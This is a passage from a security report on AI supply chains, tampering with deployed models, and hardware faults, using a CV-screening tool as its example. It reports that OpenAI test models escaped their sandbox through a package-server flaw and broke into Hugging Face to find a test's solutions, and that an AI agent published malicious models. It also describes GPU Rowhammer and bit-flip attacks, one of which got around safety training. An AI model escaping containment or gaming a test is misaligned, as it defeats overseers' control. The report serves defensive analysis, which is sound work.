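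Attackers do not necessarily exploit a severe flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) includes a statistical estimate from September 2026 that puts the chance of exploitation at about 0.5%. Such estimates cover only the next month and attacks in general, so they are of little use in judging the risk to a company that an attacker has singled out.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects people who do give permission. In some cases the library fetched a newer version of the code than the one it had just looked up. A publisher with a good reputation could briefly add hostile code and then remove it. The library printed a warning but ran the code anyway.

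### Malicious repositories and what the counts mean

Some attackers persuade users to run hostile code themselves, so they don't need a flaw in the loader. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. It added an instruction to run a script, which installed software that steals passwords and other data from Windows computers. Neither safetensors nor a better trust check would have protected someone who followed that instruction.

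*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, says the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the attack reached, and the CV company shouldn't treat popularity on a hub as a sign of safety.

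Düzgün's scan, published by the security project Malspark, gives a much smaller figure. On 26 November 2026 it covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, or about one per 655,000 repositories. By the next day, the five had 2,428 downloads.

Düzgün calls these downloads "2400+ Victims" in the article's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers could be far lower than the number of downloads, because a download alone did no harm in these cases. A user or an AI agent still had to run a command.

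The low count is good evidence that a randomly chosen model is unlikely to carry this kind of attack, but weaker evidence that hubs are safe. It leaves out models that Hugging Face had removed before that day, such as the fake Privacy Filter. An attacker can also make a model hostile after a scan. The attacker behind Mir2k changed the templates days after uploading the files. An attacker targeting a particular company may also need only one download from one repository.

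AI can make such attacks easier to attempt. ThreatRoundup describes research by the security company JFrog on an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 that published malicious models on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. Nobody has identified the person directing it. The first model carried the same hostile program in Python and pickle files, and its template contained code meant to escape from the template engine. The agent tested the model on its own machine, and the program published the agent's access key and database password 14 seconds after the upload.

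Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Two of the 13 were complete malicious models, nine were malformed test repositories, and two were for stolen data.

### Hostile packages

The CV tool also depends on software packages that its developers did not write. Many come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection from which an installation command can automatically fetch a package's latest version. An attacker who takes over a trusted package can therefore reach its existing users without persuading them to try a new one.

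An early example was the attack on Ultralytics, a widely used package for AI models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first compromised the project's automated build process and then its token, the digital key for publishing new versions. PyPI itself had no flaw. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that the four hostile versions used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. These versions were available for more than 12 hours.

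The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was more dangerous because it stole credentials. LiteLLM lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process. The attacker then uploaded two hostile versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. These searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. The attacker could then use any stolen publishing tokens to compromise other packages.

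Sources differ on how long the versions were online and how many times they were downloaded. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the versions were online for about 40 minutes, and the company FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes from PyPI's logs. The two download totals work out to roughly 780 and 1,020 a minute, so the sources disagree mainly about when the exposure ended. Neither total is the number of victims, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

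Many users received the hostile versions without choosing them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the hostile versions. The CV company could therefore have installed a hostile version without having heard of LiteLLM. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed package versions, were not affected.

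### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets. It used a loader that accepted code from a repository and a template in a configuration file, two routes that also exist for models. The attacker collected credentials, moved into several internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published packages were clean.

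Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had made them less likely to refuse. The models were looking for the test's solutions, which they correctly guessed might be on Hugging Face. They had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through a server, and they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

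OpenAI calls the incident unprecedented. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy as new but the individual steps as ordinary. If so, ordinary defences still apply but must work faster. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day.

### How much scanning and isolation can do

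No single measure would have stopped all these attacks.

| Measure | Would have blocked | Would not have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only safetensors weights | The pickle files in JFrog's case | The Python files in the same repository |
| Fixing a model to one revision | Changes between the two Diffusers downloads | The Transformers flaw, if that revision already contained the hostile field |
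| Fixing packages to versions already in use | The hostile LiteLLM versions | The Diffusers flaws, if the company already used a vulnerable version |
| Allowing outbound traffic only to Hugging Face | LiteLLM's theft of credentials | The theft of credentials in JFrog's case |

Scanning works best when the scanner checks for something precisely defined. A tool that can parse GGUF can calculate where the last tensor ends and report any bytes after it. General antivirus software may miss the same bytes because, as Düzgün found, the attacker had compressed one copy of the hostile program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. It is much harder to determine whether an unfamiliar Python file is harmful, and no scanner can do so for every program. The second model in JFrog's case also avoided pickle scanning because it contained no pickles.

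A scanner can itself carry hostile code. The suspected route into LiteLLM was a security tool that its developers used. A company should therefore run its scanners without access to publishing tokens or other valuable credentials.

Pinning software to one version stops it from changing unexpectedly. PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's version number and cryptographic fingerprint. The CV company can pin a model by naming one exact revision of its repository. But pinning doesn't make the chosen version safe, and it can leave known flaws in place. A company that pinned a version of Diffusers earlier than 0.38.0 has to change the pin to get the fix.

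Waiting a few days before installing new releases helps against attacks that others discover quickly. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been more than enough for the LiteLLM attack. Security fixes need an exception because they are new releases too. If everyone waited, some attacks might take longer to discover, because users help report them. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users.

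Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. Pluto Security, whose researchers found the Transformers flaw, advised companies to test models in isolated environments, restrict outbound network access and reduce the number of accessible credentials, according to SecurityBrief. The CV company could first load a new model on a machine without customer data, passwords or a network connection. That test would miss a program that stays inactive until it runs on a real production system. The second model in JFrog's case searched for the settings of what looked like one specific model-serving platform.

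The live CV tool therefore needs isolation too. The process that runs the model needs the weights and the current CV, but not the company's cloud administration keys or email service password. It also has little reason to connect to the outside world. Hostile code running in an isolated process could still read CVs and alter scores, but it would have fewer secrets to steal and more difficulty sending them out.

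Restrictions on outbound traffic have to treat downloads and uploads differently. In JFrog's case, the program sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, a site that many AI companies allow. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. The software that enforces the restriction also needs prompt updates and monitoring, because in OpenAI's incident the models broke through the package server, which was the only permitted route out of the test environment.

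In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, says the defences that now matter are "the unglamorous ones". He means controlling outbound traffic, dividing up networks, managing credentials carefully and fast detection. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence for these measures than for buying another scanner.

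### Ordinary flaws with an AI-specific exception

Most of these weaknesses, like unsafe file formats, are ordinary software vulnerabilities under Nolte and colleagues' test, because a CV tool with hand-written rules could also follow a hostile configuration field or install a compromised package. Zaban and Shani likewise say the flaws they found are old types that return in AI software because companies adopt it so quickly.

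Hugging Face says AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" in their data-processing pipelines. The flaws are the same as elsewhere, but an AI company is exposed to them more often. Few other businesses routinely load large files from strangers, with code attached, on machines that also hold valuable credentials.

A chat template with hidden instructions, by contrast, works only because a model reads the added sentences and may follow them, so it would be harmless in a rule-based tool. It also fits the idea of model poisoning. There may be no software bug to fix, so the CV company has to compare the template with the original developer's version or write its own.

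The people who can repair ordinary flaws are often not the ones the AI Act holds responsible. Only Hugging Face's developers could properly move the trust check in Diffusers, and only the hub can remove a malicious repository for everyone. But the general duty in Article 15(5) falls on the CV company, which can't meet it by blaming a defect in a free library. The company has to know which libraries it uses, follow their security notices and install the fixes.

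The Hacker News reports that the maintainers of Diffusers advised users who can't upgrade immediately to reduce the risk by loading models only from sources they have audited and checking local copies for unexpected Python files.

That advice helps only after someone has announced the flaw. Zaban and Shani reported the first two Diffusers flaws on 19 March 2026, and the corrected version came out on 30 April. For those 42 days, a company using the library had no fix to install and probably could not have known it needed one. Its protection depended on where it got its models and on what the loading software could access.

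## Unauthorised changes to a model in service

Hostile code on the CV company's server, or an employee with a valid login, can alter a sound tool after the company has tested and approved it. Comparing the running tool with the approved copy can expose this alteration in service, but not a poisoned model, because the approved copy is poisoned too.

### What there is to change

The weights are only one of several targets.

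| What changes | Example in the CV tool | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk | An intruder overwrites part of the model file | The configuration |
| Weights in memory | One bit flips on the graphics card | The file on disk |
| Adapter (the small set of fine-tuned weights) | An intruder swaps the 40-megabyte file for one trained on different scores | The base model |
| System prompt | A new sentence favours applicants from one recruitment agency | All the weights |
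| Decoding settings | A higher "temperature" makes scores erratic | The weights and the prompt |
| Version pointer | The label "live" points to last year's model | Every model file |

Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives the warehouse manager a 90% chance of a 78 and a 10% chance of a 41. At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square roots, about 0.95 and 0.32, and rescales them, so the 41 comes up 25% of the time.

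Someone can change which model is in service without altering any model file. Serving software often loads whichever version a label names, so moving the label back to last year's model brings back every weakness the company has since fixed. Checking last year's files against their own fingerprints would not reveal the change, because the files are genuine.

An attacker who wants to give a model a particular bias will usually find the prompt easiest to change, because it is written in plain language and changes to it take effect at once. Editing individual weights by hand is more likely to break the model than to produce the intended bias.

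### One bit in a 16-bit number

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent *e* between 0 and 31, and ten give a fraction *m* between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values,

weight = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *m* is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes *e* to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the weight far less.

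| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. If the weight is 0.5 and its input is 0.2, their product jumps from 0.1 to about 6,554, which is far larger than the other products the model adds to it. The error then spreads through the later layers.

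Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits how much a single bit flip can change them. These numbers run from −128 to 127, so flipping the top bit can turn 64 into −64 but not into 32,768. This protection is only partial, because *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that brings language models close to random guessing with a single flip, in both floating-point and whole-number formats. The altered weight also stays within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss it.

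### Flipping bits on a graphics card

An attacker can flip bits without permission to write to the memory that holds them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from nearby rows, and a bit flips if its cell loses enough charge before the chip next refreshes it. This effect, known as Rowhammer, happens in the hardware, where the software that enforces permissions can't detect it.

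Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers. The attacker only needed to run ordinary programs on the same card as the victim, taking turns with the victim's software. Error-correcting memory was off, and the victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak cell. The researchers found eight weak cells in the four sections of memory they tested.

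Researchers attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, making 50 attempts on each and reporting the worst result. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 71.26% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect, as expected, because they change a weight's value far less. The same methods produced no bit flips on an A100 data-centre card or an RTX 3080.

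Three attacks in 2026 went further. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable. They also used bit flips on the card to read and write all of the host computer's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that such an attack works only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.

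In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took control of the host even with the IOMMU on. By flipping bits in the tables that record which memory belongs to which program, they gained access to everything on the graphics card. They then replaced a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library while it was in the card's memory. The accuracy of image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were unchanged, so comparing them with the approved copy would not have revealed the tampering.

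The third attack is the most serious for defenders because it works with error correction switched on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Error correction during the attack | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
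| GDDRHammer | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | Off | Access to all host memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On, for the A6000 | Crashes and control of the host |

The accuracy figures come from image classifiers. A CV tool with comparable damage would probably write nonsense, which its output checks would catch, so the attack would cause an outage rather than a hidden bias. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that even some less damaging flips made language models frequently produce blank space or line breaks.

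*TFL* (2026) cites two earlier attacks that did subtler damage. One made a language model's answers wrong but still fluent, and the other got around safety training with fewer than 25 bit flips. Most earlier attacks on language models could not dictate a particular answer. This limit would matter less to an attacker with the access that GPUBreach gives, because they could write any value to any weight.

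Renting a whole card instead of sharing one keeps other customers off the card that holds the CV tool's weights. Rowhammer is still possible, because an attacker can also launch it from a program without special privileges on the company's own machine, such as a compromised software package. The risk also depends heavily on the type of card. GPUThor reports no flips on the newer cards it tested, or on those with the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres.

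### What error-correcting memory stops

Workstation cards appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This byte lets the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the hardware "corrects" the wrong bit and gives no warning.

In July 2025, Nvidia recommended switching on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). This would have stopped GPUHammer with a reasonable overhead of about 6.5% of the card's memory and a slowdown of 3% to 10% in the researchers' machine-learning tests. However, the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default.

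GPUThor causes so many bit flips that several sometimes occur in the same 16 bytes. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused a double error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until a reset. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, the card is out of service 23% of the time. The researchers also gained full control of the host, in one case by using corrupted data in the ten milliseconds before the hardware stopped their program. That method needed the IOMMU to be off. Another method worked with the IOMMU on but relied on a triple error, and the researchers found only one. Preparation took about four days and the attack under two minutes.

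The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the takeover as working on all four cards with error correction on. The researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let them switch error correction on.

Nvidia changed its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by the research computing network OSG (2026), Nvidia now advises owners to combine error correction with an active IOMMU and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. However, error counts can be misleading. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops counting after a few thousand, and that a triple error, unlike a double error, doesn't cause the card to retire the affected row.

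### When an insider edits the prompt

Editing a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers and requires no knowledge of memory chips. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it.

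xAI did not name the person. Its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review suggests an insider. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

Suppose an engineer at the CV company makes a similar edit, adding a line that favours graduates of one college. Article 15(5) of the AI Act concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and it is debatable whether that includes the engineer. On a narrow reading, a third party is someone outside the company, but the engineer works for the provider, uses a valid account and needs no flaw in the software. The legislators could have written "unauthorised persons" if they had meant to include staff, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models expressly mentions insiders.

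On a wider reading, the test is whether the company authorised the change. It allowed the engineer to propose new prompts but not to release them without review. An engineer who skips the review is acting against the company rather than on its behalf, and the vulnerability is a release process that one person can bypass. This reading also suits the purpose of the paragraph, since applicants lose their places on the shortlist whether the engineer made the edit or a thief made it using the engineer's password.

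The wider reading is convincing on "unauthorised" but stretches the meaning of "third parties". It also can't cover every insider, because an edit is harder to call unauthorised if the company lets any engineer change the live prompt on their own, and hardly unauthorised if the chief executive orders it. The company would still gain little by relying on the narrow reading. Article 17 requires it to control modifications in any case, and it may not be able to tell from its logs whether a change came from a dishonest engineer or from an outsider with a stolen password, who is clearly a third party.

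Users noticed the change to Grok because its answers were bizarre, but nobody would notice if a CV-screening tool added five points to applicants from one college. Cheddar reports that xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise them, but not check whether the server is using them.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

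Proving that a model is unchanged starts with a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint mentioned earlier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

A digital signature makes it possible to detect when an intruder has replaced both a file and its hash. The developer signs the original hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the intruder can't produce the developer's signature for the new hash.

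OpenSSF Model Signing is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing whole models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains the procedure. The developer's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokeniser, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It can hash very large files in pieces to save time. It then signs the manifest and stores the signature separately from the model files, so the method works with any file format.

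When the CV company downloads the model, it first decides which developer's signature it will accept. Its software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to that developer, hashes the files on its own disk, and compares each result with the manifest. If someone has altered only the chat template, the weights still match but the template doesn't, so the check fails. The company should check after the download and again just before loading the model, because an intruder could change the files in between.

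Choosing the expected signer in advance is essential because an impostor can sign a malicious model with their own key and produce a valid signature. The command-line tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the expected identity along with the model and signature. Sigstore also provides short-lived certificates tied to an identity, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years.

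The base model's signature doesn't cover what the CV company adds, so the company has to sign its own adapter. It could include the system prompt, decoding settings and version number in the same manifest. If the server also refuses any version older than the newest approved one, moving the pointer back to an earlier version no longer works.

Adoption has begun but is far from general. The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the specification as already integrated into NGC and Google's model hub Kaggle, whereas HiddenLayer describes both hubs as "actively adopting" it. All these accounts come from organisations that worked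 on the project.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature lets users verify that a model is the one somebody signed with the developers' identity. This is a weaker guarantee than Google (2025) describes when it writes that signatures let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. A model that already contained a backdoor when it was signed still passes verification. An insider could also have altered the model between the end of training and the signing, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

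A provenance record documents part of a model's history. It is a signed statement that the model came from particular inputs through a particular process, such as a specific base model, set of scored CVs and training program. If the company later discovers that a recruiter scored CVs dishonestly, the records show which versions of the tool were trained on those scores. But a record is only as trustworthy as the person or system that wrote it. A signed test result has the same limitation, because the signature proves who reported the result but not that the test was good.

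The company can use attestation to check what a server is running now, which neither a signature nor a provenance record shows. In a typical design, a chip with a built-in private key records hashes of the firmware, drivers and other software as the server starts. The company sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. The company compares the hashes with the approved values before it releases the key that decrypts the model.

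A failed attestation doesn't prove an attack. According to an Nvidia advisory, attestation can fail with some older drivers because the card has repaired a defective part of its memory. If the machine measured its software at nine o'clock, a successful attestation can't reveal a bit that flipped at ten, and it covers the system prompt only if someone included the prompt in the measurements.

### Checks while the tool is running

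Changes after start-up call for repeated checks, each of which covers only some of the possible targets.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum of the weights in memory | A flipped bit or a swapped adapter | A changed prompt, or GPUBreach's altered instruction |
| Fixed test CVs | Broken weights, and changes that affect many scores | A change that affects only CVs unlike the test ones |
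| Approval by two people | A lone employee's edit to the prompt | A bit flip, or two people who collude |

The company can check for changes to the weights while the tool runs by recalculating a checksum, a short number calculated from the weights. Eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, and a card that reads 700 gigabytes a second can read them all in about 23 milliseconds. The serving software often rearranges or rounds the weights as it loads them, so the company needs a reference checksum from a trusted load as well as the hash of the file. An intruder who controls the card could also alter the program that calculates the checksum.

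Fixed test queries check the whole tool at once. The company could submit 50 invented CVs every hour and compare the scores with those from the day it approved the tool. This would catch GPUBreach's altered instruction, which ruins nearly every answer, but would probably miss a rule that affects one CV in 1,000. A random set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including an affected CV, and resubmitting the same 50 doesn't improve the odds. The company would need about 3,000 different CVs for a 95% chance.

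The test CVs should also look like real ones and arrive through an ordinary customer account, or an insider could write a prompt that treats them differently. If the company sets the temperature to zero for the test so that scores are repeatable, it won't notice if someone has raised the temperature for real applicants, but it can check that setting directly.

Approval by two people helps against the kind of change made to Grok, but only if nobody can bypass it. The CV company could require two employees to sign each release with separate keys and program the server to reject any prompt, adapter or settings file that lacks either signature. An administrator who controls the server could still remove that rule, so the rule needs the same two signatures. The company should also run its attestation checks from a machine that this administrator can't change.

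## Faults that occur without an attacker

A tool that scores CVs can lower a warehouse manager's score from 78 to 41 without anyone attacking it. A chip can miscalculate, a software update can introduce a bug, or a supplier can replace a component. The job market can also change while the tool stays the same, and the tool's own scores can distort the data it later relies on.

Ordinary software often stops when something goes wrong, for example when a date field contains a word. A fault rarely stops a language model, because the model's last step turns almost any set of numbers into probabilities for the next token. If one token is wrong, the model continues from it, usually in fluent text.

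| Source of the fault | Example in the CV tool | Why the answer still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A chip multiplies two numbers wrongly | The wrong product is still a valid number |
| Serving software | An update drops the most likely token | The second most likely token usually fits the sentence |
| Supplier | A new model version scores everyone four points lower | Each score is plausible by itself |
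| Environment | A hospital starts using a tool built for warehouses | The model scores any CV, however unfamiliar |
| The tool's own influence | Employers hire only people the tool ranks highly | New data seem to confirm the old scores |

### Chips that miscalculate without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Radiation can cause it, but in 2021 engineers at Facebook and Google reported that defects in the chips were a much more common cause than previously assumed.

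*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to a single core, or processing unit, of one CPU. The core correctly calculated 1.1^52 as 142 after rounding down, but returned 0 for 1.1^53, which should be 156. When it made this kind of error while calculating a file's size, the software treated the file as empty and didn't write it. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty CPUs.

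Google's engineers call such cores "mercurial". *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) puts their number at a few per several thousand machines, which is similar to Facebook's rate. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2025), now reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from radiation. These figures measure how common defective chips are, not how often they give a wrong answer.

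The faulty core at Facebook made the same mistake every time it received the same numbers. If the CV tool ran on such a chip, a CV scored twice could get the same wrong score both times, and tests on other CVs might not reveal the fault. Error-correcting memory wouldn't necessarily help, because it protects stored numbers and not the arithmetic.

Checking for impossible values catches very little of the data corruption caused by hardware defects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. About 51% were zeros and 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. The share of zeros partly reflects the simulation's set-up, because the memory held zeros at the start and some defects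 stopped the chip from overwriting them.

### Silent corruption during training

Training a large model can use thousands of chips for months, so even rare defects show up. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, and Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

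*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processors. Silent corruption or other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. All 37 were traced to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All these counts leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

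To study the effects of unnoticed corruption, Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests. They used settings under which any two healthy machines give identical results. During pretraining, the loss (the measure of error that developers watch) looked practically the same on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one. On one faulty machine, the drift began only after 450 steps.

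They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one set, these models disagreed with the healthy machine's model on about 5% of questions. That is less than the effect of shuffling the training data differently, which developers routinely do at random and which changed 6.7% of the answers.

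The serious exception was one machine whose model got every question in that set wrong, whereas the healthy machine's model got 91% right. The failing model's loss had jumped too near the end of training to recover, while on other machines the loss jumped earlier and training recovered. *TrainSDC* (2026) also finds that the size of an immediate error is a poor guide to the harm. Some large errors fade as training continues, but others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

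If the CV company fine-tuned its model on a faulty machine, a small drift in the model would be much harder to find than a total failure, which any reasonable test would catch. The company could repeat the training on another machine and compare the results, but even without a fault, they would match exactly only if it had removed the normal variation between runs.

Finding the faulty machine also interrupts training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to pause training, locate the fault and return to an earlier saved copy of the model. According to the paper, these interruptions may become a major bottleneck as training uses more chips.

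### How often a hardware error changes an answer

Researchers deliberately flip bits while a model runs to estimate how many errors reach the user. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit in a randomly chosen instruction on a graphics processor. On average across six small language models, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced text that differed from the fault-free output. With eight flipped bits, the share rose to 85.6%.

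Some bit flips changed the text without causing a crash, which makes them harder to notice. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs when the flip hit one of the lowest bits, but in up to about 24% when it hit the top exponent bit, which affects a number's size most.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models on 13 tasks. One flipped bit reduced average accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 5.01 points on tasks such as programming. Errors in early and middle layers often faded because later layers compensated for them. Errors in the last three or four layers did more harm because little computation remained to correct them.

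The effect of an error also depended on when it occurred. In the multiple-choice tests the first token was the answer, so later errors had almost no effect. If the CV tool writes its score before its justification, an error at the first token can change the score, while a later one can affect only the justification. An error in a stored weight also lasts longer than a single miscalculation. In one programming test, accuracy was 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after a miscalculation while the model read the prompt, and 38.2% after a bit flipped in a weight at the same stage.

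Comparing only the final answers can miss most of the damage. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports a test on an 8-billion-weight medical model, using 43 exam questions it normally answers correctly. Bit flips in the lower 24 bits of an intermediate result had no effect. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 84.9% of 86 trials, but the answer in only 5.8%. With so few trials, the true rate of changed answers could be from about 2.5% to 13%. For the CV tool, the equivalent would be a correct score with an altered justification, which could still mislead a recruiter.

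These experiments measure how much harm an error does but not how often errors occur. Flipping a single bit may also be too mild a test. When Tung and colleagues simulated defects, fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved only one bit. A defective chip can also keep making errors until someone removes it.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Bugs in serving software can also degrade a model's output, even when the hardware works correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made Claude's answers worse.

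The first bug, which appeared on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming 1-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%.

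Anthropic introduced the second bug on 25 August through a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug surfaced after Anthropic tried to improve the code that chooses each token. In its late August rewrite, Anthropic removed a December 2024 workaround that it believed it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes dropped the most probable one. If the CV model gives a score of 78 a 90% chance and a score of 41 a 10% chance, it can only output 41 when the method drops 78.

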